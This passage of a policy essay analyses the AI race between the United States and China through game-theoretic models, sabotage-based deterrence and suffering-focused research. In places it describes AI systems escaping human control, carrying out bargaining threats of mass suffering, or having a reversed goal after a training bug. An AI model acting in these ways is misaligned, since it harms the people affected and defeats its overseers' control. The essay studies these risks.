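*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, so a winner that chose 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

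*Enmity*, written e, is how much each team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it doesn't care who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are n teams, none of which knows how capable any of them is, and all choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e if the AI works, so the cut gains the team about ε × s × e/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The cut therefore costs ε/n. Teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

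s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. Greater enmity leads teams to choose less safety because it increases what they gain from each cut in safety but doesn't change what they lose. The table shows the result for two teams when µ is 1.

| Enmity | Value of a rival's success | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
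| 2 | −1 | 75% |
| 5 | −4 | 90% |

Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph, but leave them out of their analysis. The last two rows extend the formula to these teams. Anyone who thinks the rival's permanent rule would be worse than extinction has an enmity above 1. When both teams feel this way, each team's fear of the other leads it to take greater risks with everyone's survival.

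This leaves both teams worse off. With an enmity of 1, each has an expected value of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen full safety. But neither can raise its own safety without making the other more likely to win.

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this model. With two teams, µ at 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that finds out it is weak has more reason to gamble. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1. This supports the argument that a longer lead allows more safety work, but it also means that a leader can do less of it when its rival is terrified of losing.

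Despite the finding about information, transparency can still help in a joint slowdown, because two states that have agreed to slow down can use information about each other to check compliance. The teams in this model choose once and can't make agreements, so they can use the information only to decide how much risk to take.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. They consider two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and four quantities:

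- **Capability gap.** The larger the gap, the more likely the frontrunner is to win if both states make the same choice.
- **Winner's advantage (W).** This runs from 0 to 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W.
- **Cost of uncontrolled AI (C).** Both states get −C if the winner loses control. A safe win is worth 1, so a C of 5 means that the catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
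- **Uncertainty.** The more uncertain the technology, the less a capability lead or a burst of speed affects who wins.

Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15% risk of catastrophe, while a winner that paused has none. If the states are equally capable and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale), a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If uncertainty is twice as high, its chance rises only to 68%, so it has less reason to race.

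The best choice for each state may depend on what the other does, which leads to four possible situations, or "worlds":

- **Safe Harmony.** Catastrophe is so costly that both states pause.
- **Trust.** Each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- **Preemption.** Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than the added risk of catastrophe.
- **Subversion.** The frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races to overtake it.

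Suppose the states are equally capable, uncertainty is low and W is 1. Under the model's formulas, both states race if C is below about 1.6 and both pause if C is above about 8.9. Between those values, they are in the world of Trust.

Subversion, in which the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, requires a capability gap. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and the harm from a catastrophe, C, is 2. The frontrunner then does better to pause whatever the laggard does. But once the frontrunner pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, and at this level of harm it considers the gamble worthwhile. A leading state that uses its lead to improve safety may therefore tempt a desperate rival to take more risks.

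Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, which would make a pause easier to sustain. As evidence, they cite open letters from leading researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the government safety institutes that followed. However, calls to beat China suggest that many Americans also see losing as worse than they once did, which would make a pause harder to sustain.

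### When losing is worse than nothing

Because W can't exceed 1, a state never gets less than 0 when its rival wins safely. Someone who fears permanent tyranny might value that outcome far below 0. The model's formulas still work for W above 1, so they can show what would change. The table assumes equally capable states and low uncertainty. Its final column is an addition to the model, explained below.

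| W | Value if the rival wins safely | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races | C needed to keep a settlement that ends the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −1 | 4.2 | 18.7 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −4 | 11.9 | 48.3 | 0 |

As the rival's victory gets worse, a pause becomes harder to sustain. At W = 2, catastrophe has to be more than four times as bad as a safe win is good before either state will keep a mutual pause. At W = 5, the threshold is nearly twelve times. A state that considers catastrophe and the rival's victory about equally bad will always race.

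This happens because the states in the model keep competing during a pause, but safely, until one of them wins. If two equally capable states both pause, each still has a 50% chance of losing. At W = 2, this safe contest is worth 0 to each state, since each has an even chance of getting 1 or −1.

The final column assumes that the states instead settle permanently and each keeps a secure share worth 0.5. A state that breaks this settlement has an 82% chance of winning and an 18% chance of losing to its rival. The worse the rival's victory would be, the less attractive it is to break the settlement. At W = 2, C needs to be only 0.1 for both states to keep it.

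Fear of the rival can therefore strengthen a settlement, provided the settlement removes the danger that either side will win, but it also makes suspicion more dangerous. At W = 2, a state that believes its rival has already started racing will join in unless C is above 18.7. Over nearly the whole range of plausible costs, each state's choice then depends on what it thinks the other is doing.

### A dilemma of trust

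Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China are actually in this situation. For the sake of argument, they accept the two assumptions they think the case for racing needs: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous.

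A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has a strong reason to attack before the other side finishes its AI project. The other side is also more likely to lose control of its AI, because the AI could outclass every other military only if it improved very fast, and fast improvement leaves little time to work out how to control it. If the project still succeeds, the few people who control the AI could overpower their own country's institutions.

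Racing can still seem necessary for survival. In one example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers every outcome of China doing so as disastrous as loss of control. A government that wants to minimise its chance of disaster will build, as Kavka's principle would recommend.

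But the 20% depends partly on what China expects the United States to do, so Washington can influence it. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a *trust dilemma* rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side prefers restraint if the other shows restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

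With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

This depends heavily on the assumption that holding back alone is barely worse than a mutual race. Suppose the rival's victory were 20 points worse than in their example, and each state had an even chance of winning a mutual race. The score for holding back alone would fall to −20 and the score for a mutual race to −9. A state would then need to be 58% confident that the other will hold back to justify doing so itself. If the rival's victory were 200 points worse, it would need to be 93% confident. Mutual restraint is still the best outcome for both, so the dilemma is still one of trust, but resolving it requires far more trust.

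Governments can't create that confidence with promises alone. Breaking a public pledge damages a state's reputation, but Katzke and Futerman think no realistic reputational penalty would matter to a state that believed its survival was at stake. They put more hope in verification, which lets each side see what the other is doing.

But inspections can expose other secrets, as the Soviets feared they would under the Baruch Plan. Katzke and Futerman cite research suggesting that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from its civilian counterpart, and when the weapon isn't part of everyday economic and military life. AI in general fails both tests. They think a superintelligence project might pass, because it would need enormous data centres that other countries could see being built. They acknowledge this could change if developers learned to spread training over many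 sites or use much less computing power, so verification may work well only for a limited time.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears its rival's victory can try to win, or it can agree with the rival that neither will. It can also threaten to wreck any project that comes close to winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which any attack would bring devastating retaliation.

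*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state has reason to stop a rival's AI project whether or not the rival can control its AI. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it might gain a "strategic monopoly", a position strong enough to overcome nuclear deterrence and leave other states at its mercy. A government therefore doesn't have to decide which disaster is likelier or worse before it acts.

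The possible attacks range from covert sabotage of training runs to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already vulnerable to such attacks. They want governments to make the arrangement more stable by agreeing on a clear escalation ladder, building data centres far from cities and letting outsiders see some of what happens inside them.

Sabotaging a rival that cheats could, if it worked, be very attractive to a cautious state, because it would reduce the risk of the rival's victory without requiring a bid for dominance. In the worked example, the settlement had a 20% chance of ending in rival lock-in because the rival cheats. Suppose the other state answers any cheating with sabotage, which succeeds half the time, starts a war a tenth of the time and otherwise fails to prevent rival lock-in. The settlement now has an 8% chance of rival lock-in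 and a 2% chance of catastrophe. Both outcomes are more likely under the bid for dominance, so a state that cares little about the prize should settle however much it fears the rival.

Without such a threat, Hendrycks and colleagues expect some officials to reason like Cold War anti-Communists who said "Better dead than Red". These officials might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. In the earlier model, their enmity would be close to or above 1.

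### Would the threat work?

Critics at RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that either country could carry out the threat. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

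*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that today's AI industry is easy to disrupt. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground, security at most laboratories is poor, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. There is already a precedent for attacking data centres, since Iran bombed Amazon's facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But those are small countries without nuclear weapons, and an attack on the American or Chinese mainland would be much riskier.

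The threshold for an attack is also in dispute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, argues that effective deterrence needs a clear red line and a credible threat to respond when someone crosses it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", the point where AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. According to their reply, Abecassis objects that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. They answer that in most projections this takes months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if necessary. AI already does a growing share of AI research, so a rival might find it hard to tell when humans had stopped contributing.

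Another objection, from the RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues, is that a state might have nothing to lose by racing. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that the state's loss would be "essentially the same" whether it halted its project or had it sabotaged, since the programme ends either way. A determined state might therefore continue and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the state would also have to spend heavily on defence, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This answer is reasonable if the state prefers a balance of power to a gamble, but much weaker if it believes that whoever stops first will lose forever.

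Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that AI deterrence is unlike nuclear deterrence because a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, whereas sabotage has to succeed before the rival's project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but don't think it matters, since a state can disrupt a project without waiting to be attacked and without anyone knowing who did it. The difference does matter for stability, though, because a state that has to strike before a deadline is under pressure to act on doubtful evidence, while a nuclear power that can retaliate at any time can wait to see whether a warning is false.

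Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the original paper on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a forecast that countries will use force to stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. That forecast could be right even if MAIM is a poor policy. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many complaints about MAIM are really about any race to superintelligence, because states would be tempted to attack each other's projects even if nobody had recommended it.

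*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled attacks, without trying to win the race or slow it. If this made a rival's lead easier to live with, it would reduce W and therefore the pressure on both sides to race.

### Who would attack first?

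*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for a state that races: war, being overtaken by its rival, and ending up with AI that nobody can control. It gives more detail on how a war might begin than *Against racing to AGI*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers.

One cause of war is uncertainty about which side is stronger. Spies can count missiles and aircraft, but even AI developers can't measure their systems' abilities very precisely, so both governments could expect to win. One side might also enter the conflict without knowing that its military networks already contained the other's hidden software. An AI race would also encourage armies to automate their decisions, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis.

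The other cause is fear that the balance is about to shift, which makes fighting now seem better than fighting later. The same reasoning persuaded Russell in the 1940s. An AI that could find submarines or shoot down every missile would make a nuclear deterrent useless. Fearon doubts that this is possible. In his contribution to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), as Rendall and colleagues summarise it, he argues that states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. If he is right, states have much less to fear from losing the race. But a government that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail might still be quick to attack.

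In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash present a framework of several conditions that affect how tempting it is to attack an AI project. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to think an attack is unlikely: many policymakers still treat superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not stop a large programme, and it is hard to imagine going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself rapidly.

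The danger therefore depends on how seriously governments take superintelligence. A government that takes it seriously has reasons both to race and to attack, while one that dismisses it has little reason to do either. Katzke and Futerman point out that this creates a dilemma for the country in the lead. If rivals can steal its models, it can't keep its lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to use force. They think the leader could avoid a significant risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what it was building, did not know about the project, or believed they could win. But if rivals did not understand it, there would be no reason to race. Secrecy is probably impossible for a project of that size, and rivals who believe they can win would make the race so close that nobody has time for safety.

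Rendall and colleagues raise a similar objection to Aschenbrenner's plan for a long American lead, which seems to depend on China letting the United States reach superintelligence first and then accepting American terms.

Some measures could make AI safer without changing who is likely to win. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing alignment research in the same spirit, because no state benefits when its rival loses control of an AI. Sharing this research should reduce the risk of a shared catastrophe even if neither side trusts the other enough to slow down. It would probably do little to reassure a government whose main fear is that its rival will keep control of its AI.

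### Promises from a future winner

A leader could try to calm its rival by promising not to exploit its lead. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and Amodei wants democracies to share the benefits of AI widely. But rivals have little reason to believe such promises. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

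The problem would remain even if the leaders who made the promise were sincere. States keep agreements partly because breaking them can bring retaliation or lose them allies. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could break its word without fear of punishment, so the greater its advantage, the less its rivals can rely on its earlier promises. Later leaders might also want different things, or a small group might seize control of the winning state and ignore its predecessors' agreements.

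A cautious rival will be especially hard to reassure. Suppose a rival can either accept the leader's promise or attack the leader's data centres. It values a kept promise at 0.5 and an attack, including its risks, at −0.2. If it values a broken promise at −1, it should accept when it thinks the leader is at least 53% likely to keep its word. If a broken promise would mean permanent subjection, which it values at −10, it needs to be at least 93% confident. A rival that fears defeat as much as the leader does could therefore choose to attack without being aggressive.

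A leader's promise to its rival can be more convincing if the leader gives up some of its power to break it. It could share advanced chips or models before the race is over, or run the most dangerous research jointly with its rival. It could also leave its data centres open to attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. A rival might believe the promise because each of these steps reduces the leader's chance of dominance.

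Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might one day help countries make binding commitments. This could solve the problem that makes the race so dangerous, but the states would need it before either of them had won.

### How a bid changes its own odds

Suppose the worked example's odds for the bid are correct only if the rival carries on as before. The rival might instead attack or speed up its own programme. The numbers below are invented.

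| Rival's response | Chance of this response | Dominance | Shared catastrophe | Rival lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 50% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Speeds up | 30% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Attacks | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| **Overall** | | **56%** | **29%** | **15%** |

If the prize is negligible and the settlement still has a 20% chance of rival lock-in, the bid is now better only for someone who thinks rival lock-in is more than 5.8 times as bad as the catastrophe, up from twice as bad before. A state with a linear view should still make the bid, because a 56% chance of dominance is worth 0.56 on its own, compared with 0.40 for the settlement. The rival's response therefore matters most to states that were considering the bid out of caution.

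If a rival cheats mainly because it fears being cheated, a state that visibly holds back might reduce the risk of rival lock-in under a settlement from 20% to 15%. A bid for dominance would then be no better at preventing rival lock-in and much more likely to end in catastrophe, so a state that cared little about the prize should never make one.

A rival might also give way. Russell hoped for this in 1946 and 1947, and Aschenbrenner expects China to accept terms once it sees that it can't win. If that were likely, a bid for dominance would be safer than it first appears. But a rival is unlikely to give way if it thinks defeat would be permanent, and the cautious argument for racing assumes that it would be.

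Each side's preparations can also seem to confirm the other's fears. With the worked example's original odds for the bid, a state that sees a 12% chance of rival lock-in under a settlement should bid only if it thinks rival lock-in is more than ten times as bad as catastrophe. Suppose it then sees its rival build larger data centres, tighten secrecy and talk about winning, and raises its estimate to 20%. The threshold falls from ten times as bad to twice as bad, and the state starts its own preparations. The rival sees them and raises its estimate too. Two governments that would both have kept a settlement could each end up with good evidence that the other would not.

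## What researchers who prioritise suffering conclude

The research organisations Center on Long-Term Risk and Center for Reducing Suffering specialise in *s-risks*, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Neither called for a bid for dominance in the plans and proposals it published in 2025 and 2026, even though the cautious argument for dominance ought to appeal to people with a suffering-focused view, who have more reason than most to fear a cruel rival's victory.

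### Vast suffering and lost freedom

The Center on Long-Term Risk's introduction to the subject is *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, by Anthony DiGiovanni. He sorts s-risks by cause:

- **Agential.** Someone causes the suffering on purpose, for example out of cruelty, as a punishment or to carry out a threat.
- **Incidental.** The suffering is a side effect, as it would be if a future economy depended on the forced labour of digital minds. Philosophers disagree about whether such minds could suffer.
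- **Natural.** Nobody causes the suffering, but nobody prevents it either. Wild animals on other planets might be an example.

A permanent tyranny need not involve any of these. A world government could rule ten billion people forever, censoring what they read and forbidding them to leave Earth, but keeping them healthy and fairly content. They would have lost their freedom, and humanity would have lost most of what it could have become. On a linear view, that is nearly as bad as extinction. But there might be less severe suffering under this government than there is today. DiGiovanni's main example of large-scale suffering is factory farming, part of a meat industry that killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020. For someone who mainly counts suffering, a free civilisation that took factory farming to other planets could be far worse than a dictatorship that stayed on Earth and abolished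 it.

DiGiovanni therefore treats preventing stable totalitarianism as a separate project from reducing s-risks. Tyrannies do cause great suffering. Nearly half of North Korea's 26 million people are malnourished, and the regime tortures prisoners in its camps. But a regime would have to cause much more suffering than this to create an s-risk, and most rulers would have no motive to. In a LessWrong discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a co-author contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power but have no reason to inflict endless pain and might be open to compromise.

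Someone who cares mainly about suffering should ask how likely a rival is to be cruel on a vast scale, rather than assume that the rival's permanent victory is the worst possible outcome.

### The case for stopping a cruel ruler

Some rulers might be that cruel. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) point out that highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic dictators were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They fear that such a person could use advanced AI to cause an s-risk. Psychologists have found that these traits tend to occur together and alongside a talent for manipulation. DiGiovanni infers that people who want others to suffer may be unusually good at gaining power.

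David Althaus and several co-authors later examined belief rather than personality in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026). They define fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means to win. While a sadist may be selfish enough to accept a bribe, a fanatic may think that millions of people deserve to suffer and consider it a duty to punish them all.

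By the essay's count, fanatical ideologies were a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Fanatics of all kinds were responsible for about 174 million deaths, or 69% of the deaths from mass violence that the authors analysed, and democracies for less than 3%. The authors admit that they aren't historians and many of their classifications are uncertain.

They also surveyed people in six countries about eternal punishment. One question asked whether people should create hell, if it didn't exist, to punish all evil people forever. The authors considered respondents concerning only if they agreed, chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, compared with 19% to 25% in China, Saudi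 Arabia and Turkey.

These figures are weak evidence of what anyone would do. Only 1,084 of the 3,082 respondents passed the checks for attention, honesty and consistency, and people answer strange hypothetical questions carelessly. The researchers also used different recruitment services in different countries, so the gaps between countries are especially unreliable. But even a much smaller share would be worrying if one of those people controlled a superintelligence, because inflicting such punishment might then take little effort. Solving the alignment problem would not help, since the AI would be doing what its owner wanted.

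This concern also counts against some settlements. Althaus and co-authors warn that fanatics could cause astronomical suffering even if they controlled only 1% of the reachable universe. A treaty that left a fanatical regime permanently in charge of its own territory might keep the peace but let torture continue there forever.

Suffering-focused people may also be more willing to accept the risks of a bid for dominance. On the strictest suffering-focused views, preventing severe suffering takes absolute priority over creating happiness, so extinction, which leaves nobody to suffer, is far better than a future full of torment. A milder view, the *Asymmetry*, holds that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. McMahan rejected this view when he argued that extinction would be much worse than Soviet rule. Someone who accepts it may still think extinction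 terrible for the people it kills, but won't count the happy lives it prevents as a further loss.

In the worked example, the bid for dominance has a 20% chance of causing a shared catastrophe but cuts the risk of the rival's permanent victory from 20% to 10%. If the catastrophe would be quick extinction and the rival would be a torturer, a strict suffering-focused view favours the bid.

But the most likely rival in an AI race may not be a torturer on that scale. Althaus and his co-authors consider only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan clearly fanatical among authoritarian states. Together these countries produce about 0.5% of the world's economic output, and the authors think it "next to impossible" for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in AI. They describe China's government as authoritarian and intolerant of dissent, but pragmatic and technocratic, having long ago given up Mao's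 fanaticism. If they are right, fear of lost freedom is a better reason to race against China than fear of vast suffering.

China could change. Althaus and his co-authors argue that an authoritarian state can become totalitarian much more easily than a democracy can, because it already has the machinery of central control. But this is a reason to worry about who might take over a powerful state, and the United States faces that danger too.

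### How a contest could cause vast suffering

A contest between powerful states could itself create an s-risk. AI systems acting for different states, or for themselves, may compete for the same resources. One could try to get a better deal by threatening to make people or digital minds suffer, as in Forethought's example of Alice and Bob.

DiGiovanni stresses that this can happen even if neither side is cruel. Carrying out the threat would leave both worse off, as war usually does, but the causes of war that Fearon identified could also affect rational AI systems.

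AI systems might also disagree about what is fair. Suppose two of them must divide 100 units of a resource. One acts for the stronger state and thinks shares should reflect strength, so it commits to punishing any offer below 70. The other thinks shares should be equal and commits to punishing any offer below 50. Their demands total 120, so at least one will carry out its threat, even though both would have preferred many other divisions to a fight.

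According to DiGiovanni, a race makes such failures more likely, partly because hurried developers neglect safeguards that matter only in rare worst cases. If developers also train their systems separately, without common standards, the systems may bargain in incompatible ways and be unable to check each other's intentions.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes research on whether training AI systems on zero-sum games makes them spiteful, but the centre had not yet published the results. If such training does encourage spite, states that build AI mainly to defeat each other may be especially likely to produce spiteful systems, which could add to the danger.

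Losing control of AI could also cause vast suffering rather than extinction. An uncontrolled AI might fight other AI systems or run huge numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer. DiGiovanni also describes a *near miss*, in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI good values. An AI that is indifferent to suffering has no particular reason to cause it, but one that cares about suffering might try to increase it if a single error reversed its goal. OpenAI had a harmless accident of this kind when researchers tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made the model produce as much of it as possible.

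Even without AI systems that carry out threats, a war between great powers could bring to power fanatics who are much worse than a pragmatic rival. The United States armed Islamist fighters in Afghanistan to weaken the Soviet Union, and some of them later formed the Taliban and al-Qaeda. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also cites a "crude analysis" which found that more than 70% of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during great-power conflicts or as a direct result of them. In a future war over AI, the losing side might share its technology with fanatical allies out of desperation or spite.

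Fear of a rival can also become fanatical. In a discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* on the EA Forum, an Indonesian sociologist raised the 1965–66 massacres in Indonesia, in which anti-communists killed between 500,000 and a million people with Western encouragement. A co-author of the essay replied that such atrocities came largely from an American anti-communism so extreme that any means of defeating communism seemed justified. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be the worst possible outcome can easily come to believe that any means of preventing it is justified.

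Defenders of a bid for dominance could answer that a successful bid would end the contest, while a settlement would leave two powers able to threaten each other indefinitely. The risk of conflict counts against the bid only if conflict is more likely during the bid than over the whole life of the settlement.

### Reasons to cooperate with people who want other things

Suffering-focused researchers also have more general reasons to favour compromise. One is that groups with different values can gain from trade, which Tomasik illustrated with ecologists and animal welfarists. In a similar example from DiGiovanni, one group lobbies against space exploration because it could spread suffering, and another lobbies for it. They could perhaps both support exploration with strong protections against suffering, instead of cancelling out each other's efforts.

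Suffering-focused people are also a small minority and unlikely to control whichever state wins a race. DiGiovanni doubts that people with typical human values would protect digital minds from suffering, so a victory for democracy might not prevent an s-risk. But nearly everyone agrees that severe suffering is bad, and other groups might help to prevent it if they had to give up little to do so. DiGiovanni argues that even a minority could greatly reduce some s-risks under a political system that encouraged compromise.

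DiGiovanni also draws on Lukas Gloor, who writes about suffering-focused ethics. Gloor's idea of "minimal morality" does not require people to agree on what makes a future good. DiGiovanni connects it with a duty not to impose foreseeable risks of extremely bad outcomes on others who get nothing in return. Groups with very different ideals could accept that duty. DiGiovanni also cites Gloor, among others, for the warning that humanity may have only a limited time to cooperate. Once civilisations have spread through space, they may be too far apart to coordinate on preventing suffering or anything else.

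The Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) concludes that even well-aligned AI should be good at cooperating with agents whose values differ from its own. Its reasoning is that many agents may make decisions in similar ways if the universe is very large, so one agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that the others will too. This argument is speculative and offers little guidance on how to treat a rival government, which might reason differently.

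Most of these reasons hold only if the other side is willing to cooperate. Althaus and his co-authors point out that fanatics often see compromise as betrayal, and that their threats are more believable than their promises. No arrangement could have satisfied both the Nazis and the Jews they wanted to exterminate. Cooperation is therefore least likely to work with the rulers whose victory would cause the most suffering.

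### What the researchers recommend

The Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on making conflict between AI systems less harmful. Its main idea is the *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as it would otherwise be. For example, developers could train an AI to care as much about threats to destroy some worthless object as about threats to people. An opponent could then threaten the object instead and have the same bargaining power, but nobody would suffer if the threat were carried out.

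The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on this approach in April 2026, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). The centre has begun testing whether AI models will make rash commitments that rule out such improvements. It also studies how AI systems develop malevolent personalities and how its own proposals might backfire. A government could support all of this work whether or not it was trying to win a race.

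*The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, lists conflict and the concentration of power among the ways AI could increase suffering. It suggests measures including monitoring, restrictions on AI use and international cooperation. In *Should suffering reducers focus on AI*, the centre says it is deeply uncertain how AI will affect suffering and suggests that building up the field may be more useful than backing a particular strategy.

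Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, also urge governments to cooperate. They fear state repression, but worry equally about uncontrolled AI that inflicts suffering to deter its opponents and about AI that faithfully preserves society's present indifference to suffering. The forum post *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* goes further and argues that s-risks make the race look like "a moral trap to escape".

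*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* comes closest of these works to supporting dominance. It recommends export controls on chips, better protection against theft and keeping important data centres out of autocracies. It also warns that some kinds of cooperation could reduce the chance of an American decisive advantage. It mentions that control over computing power could support an "entente" in which democracies keep a decisive lead, but it doesn't adopt that strategy.

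These researchers recommend cooperation between the United States and China and are wary of adversarial policies. They think protecting American democracy may be more valuable than making the United States even stronger. They also deny that the world must disempower fanatics "at all cost", because trying to do so would risk conflict. Their main aim is to keep the most powerful AI away from the worst people, including any who might seize power in the United States.

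The researchers' lack of support for a bid for dominance is only modest evidence against it. DiGiovanni says that one reason to work on conflict between AI systems is that few other people do, so the researchers' priorities don't show what they think of the race.

### Three ways to weigh the disasters

People who prioritise suffering can disagree about the race because they disagree about what a shared catastrophe would be like and how bad extinction is. The following example uses invented numbers and the worked example's original odds, and it ignores the loss of freedom to isolate the effect of suffering. Suppose a future of vast suffering counts as a loss of 100, and a rival's permanent rule has a 10% chance of leading to one. The expected loss from that rule is then 10.

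The first person in the table considers extinction neutral. The second considers it a tenth as bad as vast suffering. The third considers extinction neutral but thinks a war in which AI systems carry out threats of mass suffering would be twice as bad as a cruel regime. For the third person, one in ten shared catastrophes is such a war.

| View | Average loss from a shared catastrophe | Expected loss from the bid | Expected loss from the settlement |
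|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is neutral | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Extinction is bad | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Conflict is worst of all | 20 | 5 | 2 |

If extinction is neutral, the bid is better because it halves the risk from the rival. This remains true even if the rival has only a 1% chance of causing vast suffering. But if just 5% of shared catastrophes also led to vast suffering, the bid would lose its advantage. For the rival with a 1% chance, 0.5% would be enough. Someone who favours the bid on these grounds must therefore be very confident that losing control of AI would lead to extinction and not to something worse.

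Someone who thinks extinction is bad would favour the bid only if they thought vast suffering was more than 20 times as bad. A person who regrets the loss of humanity's future would probably also regret a permanent tyranny, even one without vast suffering. If they think such a tyranny is half as bad as extinction, the threshold falls from 20 to between 15 and 16.

For the person who most fears conflict, the settlement is better as long as it prevents the war. The bid would lose its advantage if it raised the risk of such a war by even half a percentage point. But if the settlement had the same 2% chance of this war over its lifetime, the bid would be slightly better, with an expected loss of 5 compared with 6. Safe Pareto improvements could help under either strategy by making the war less terrible.

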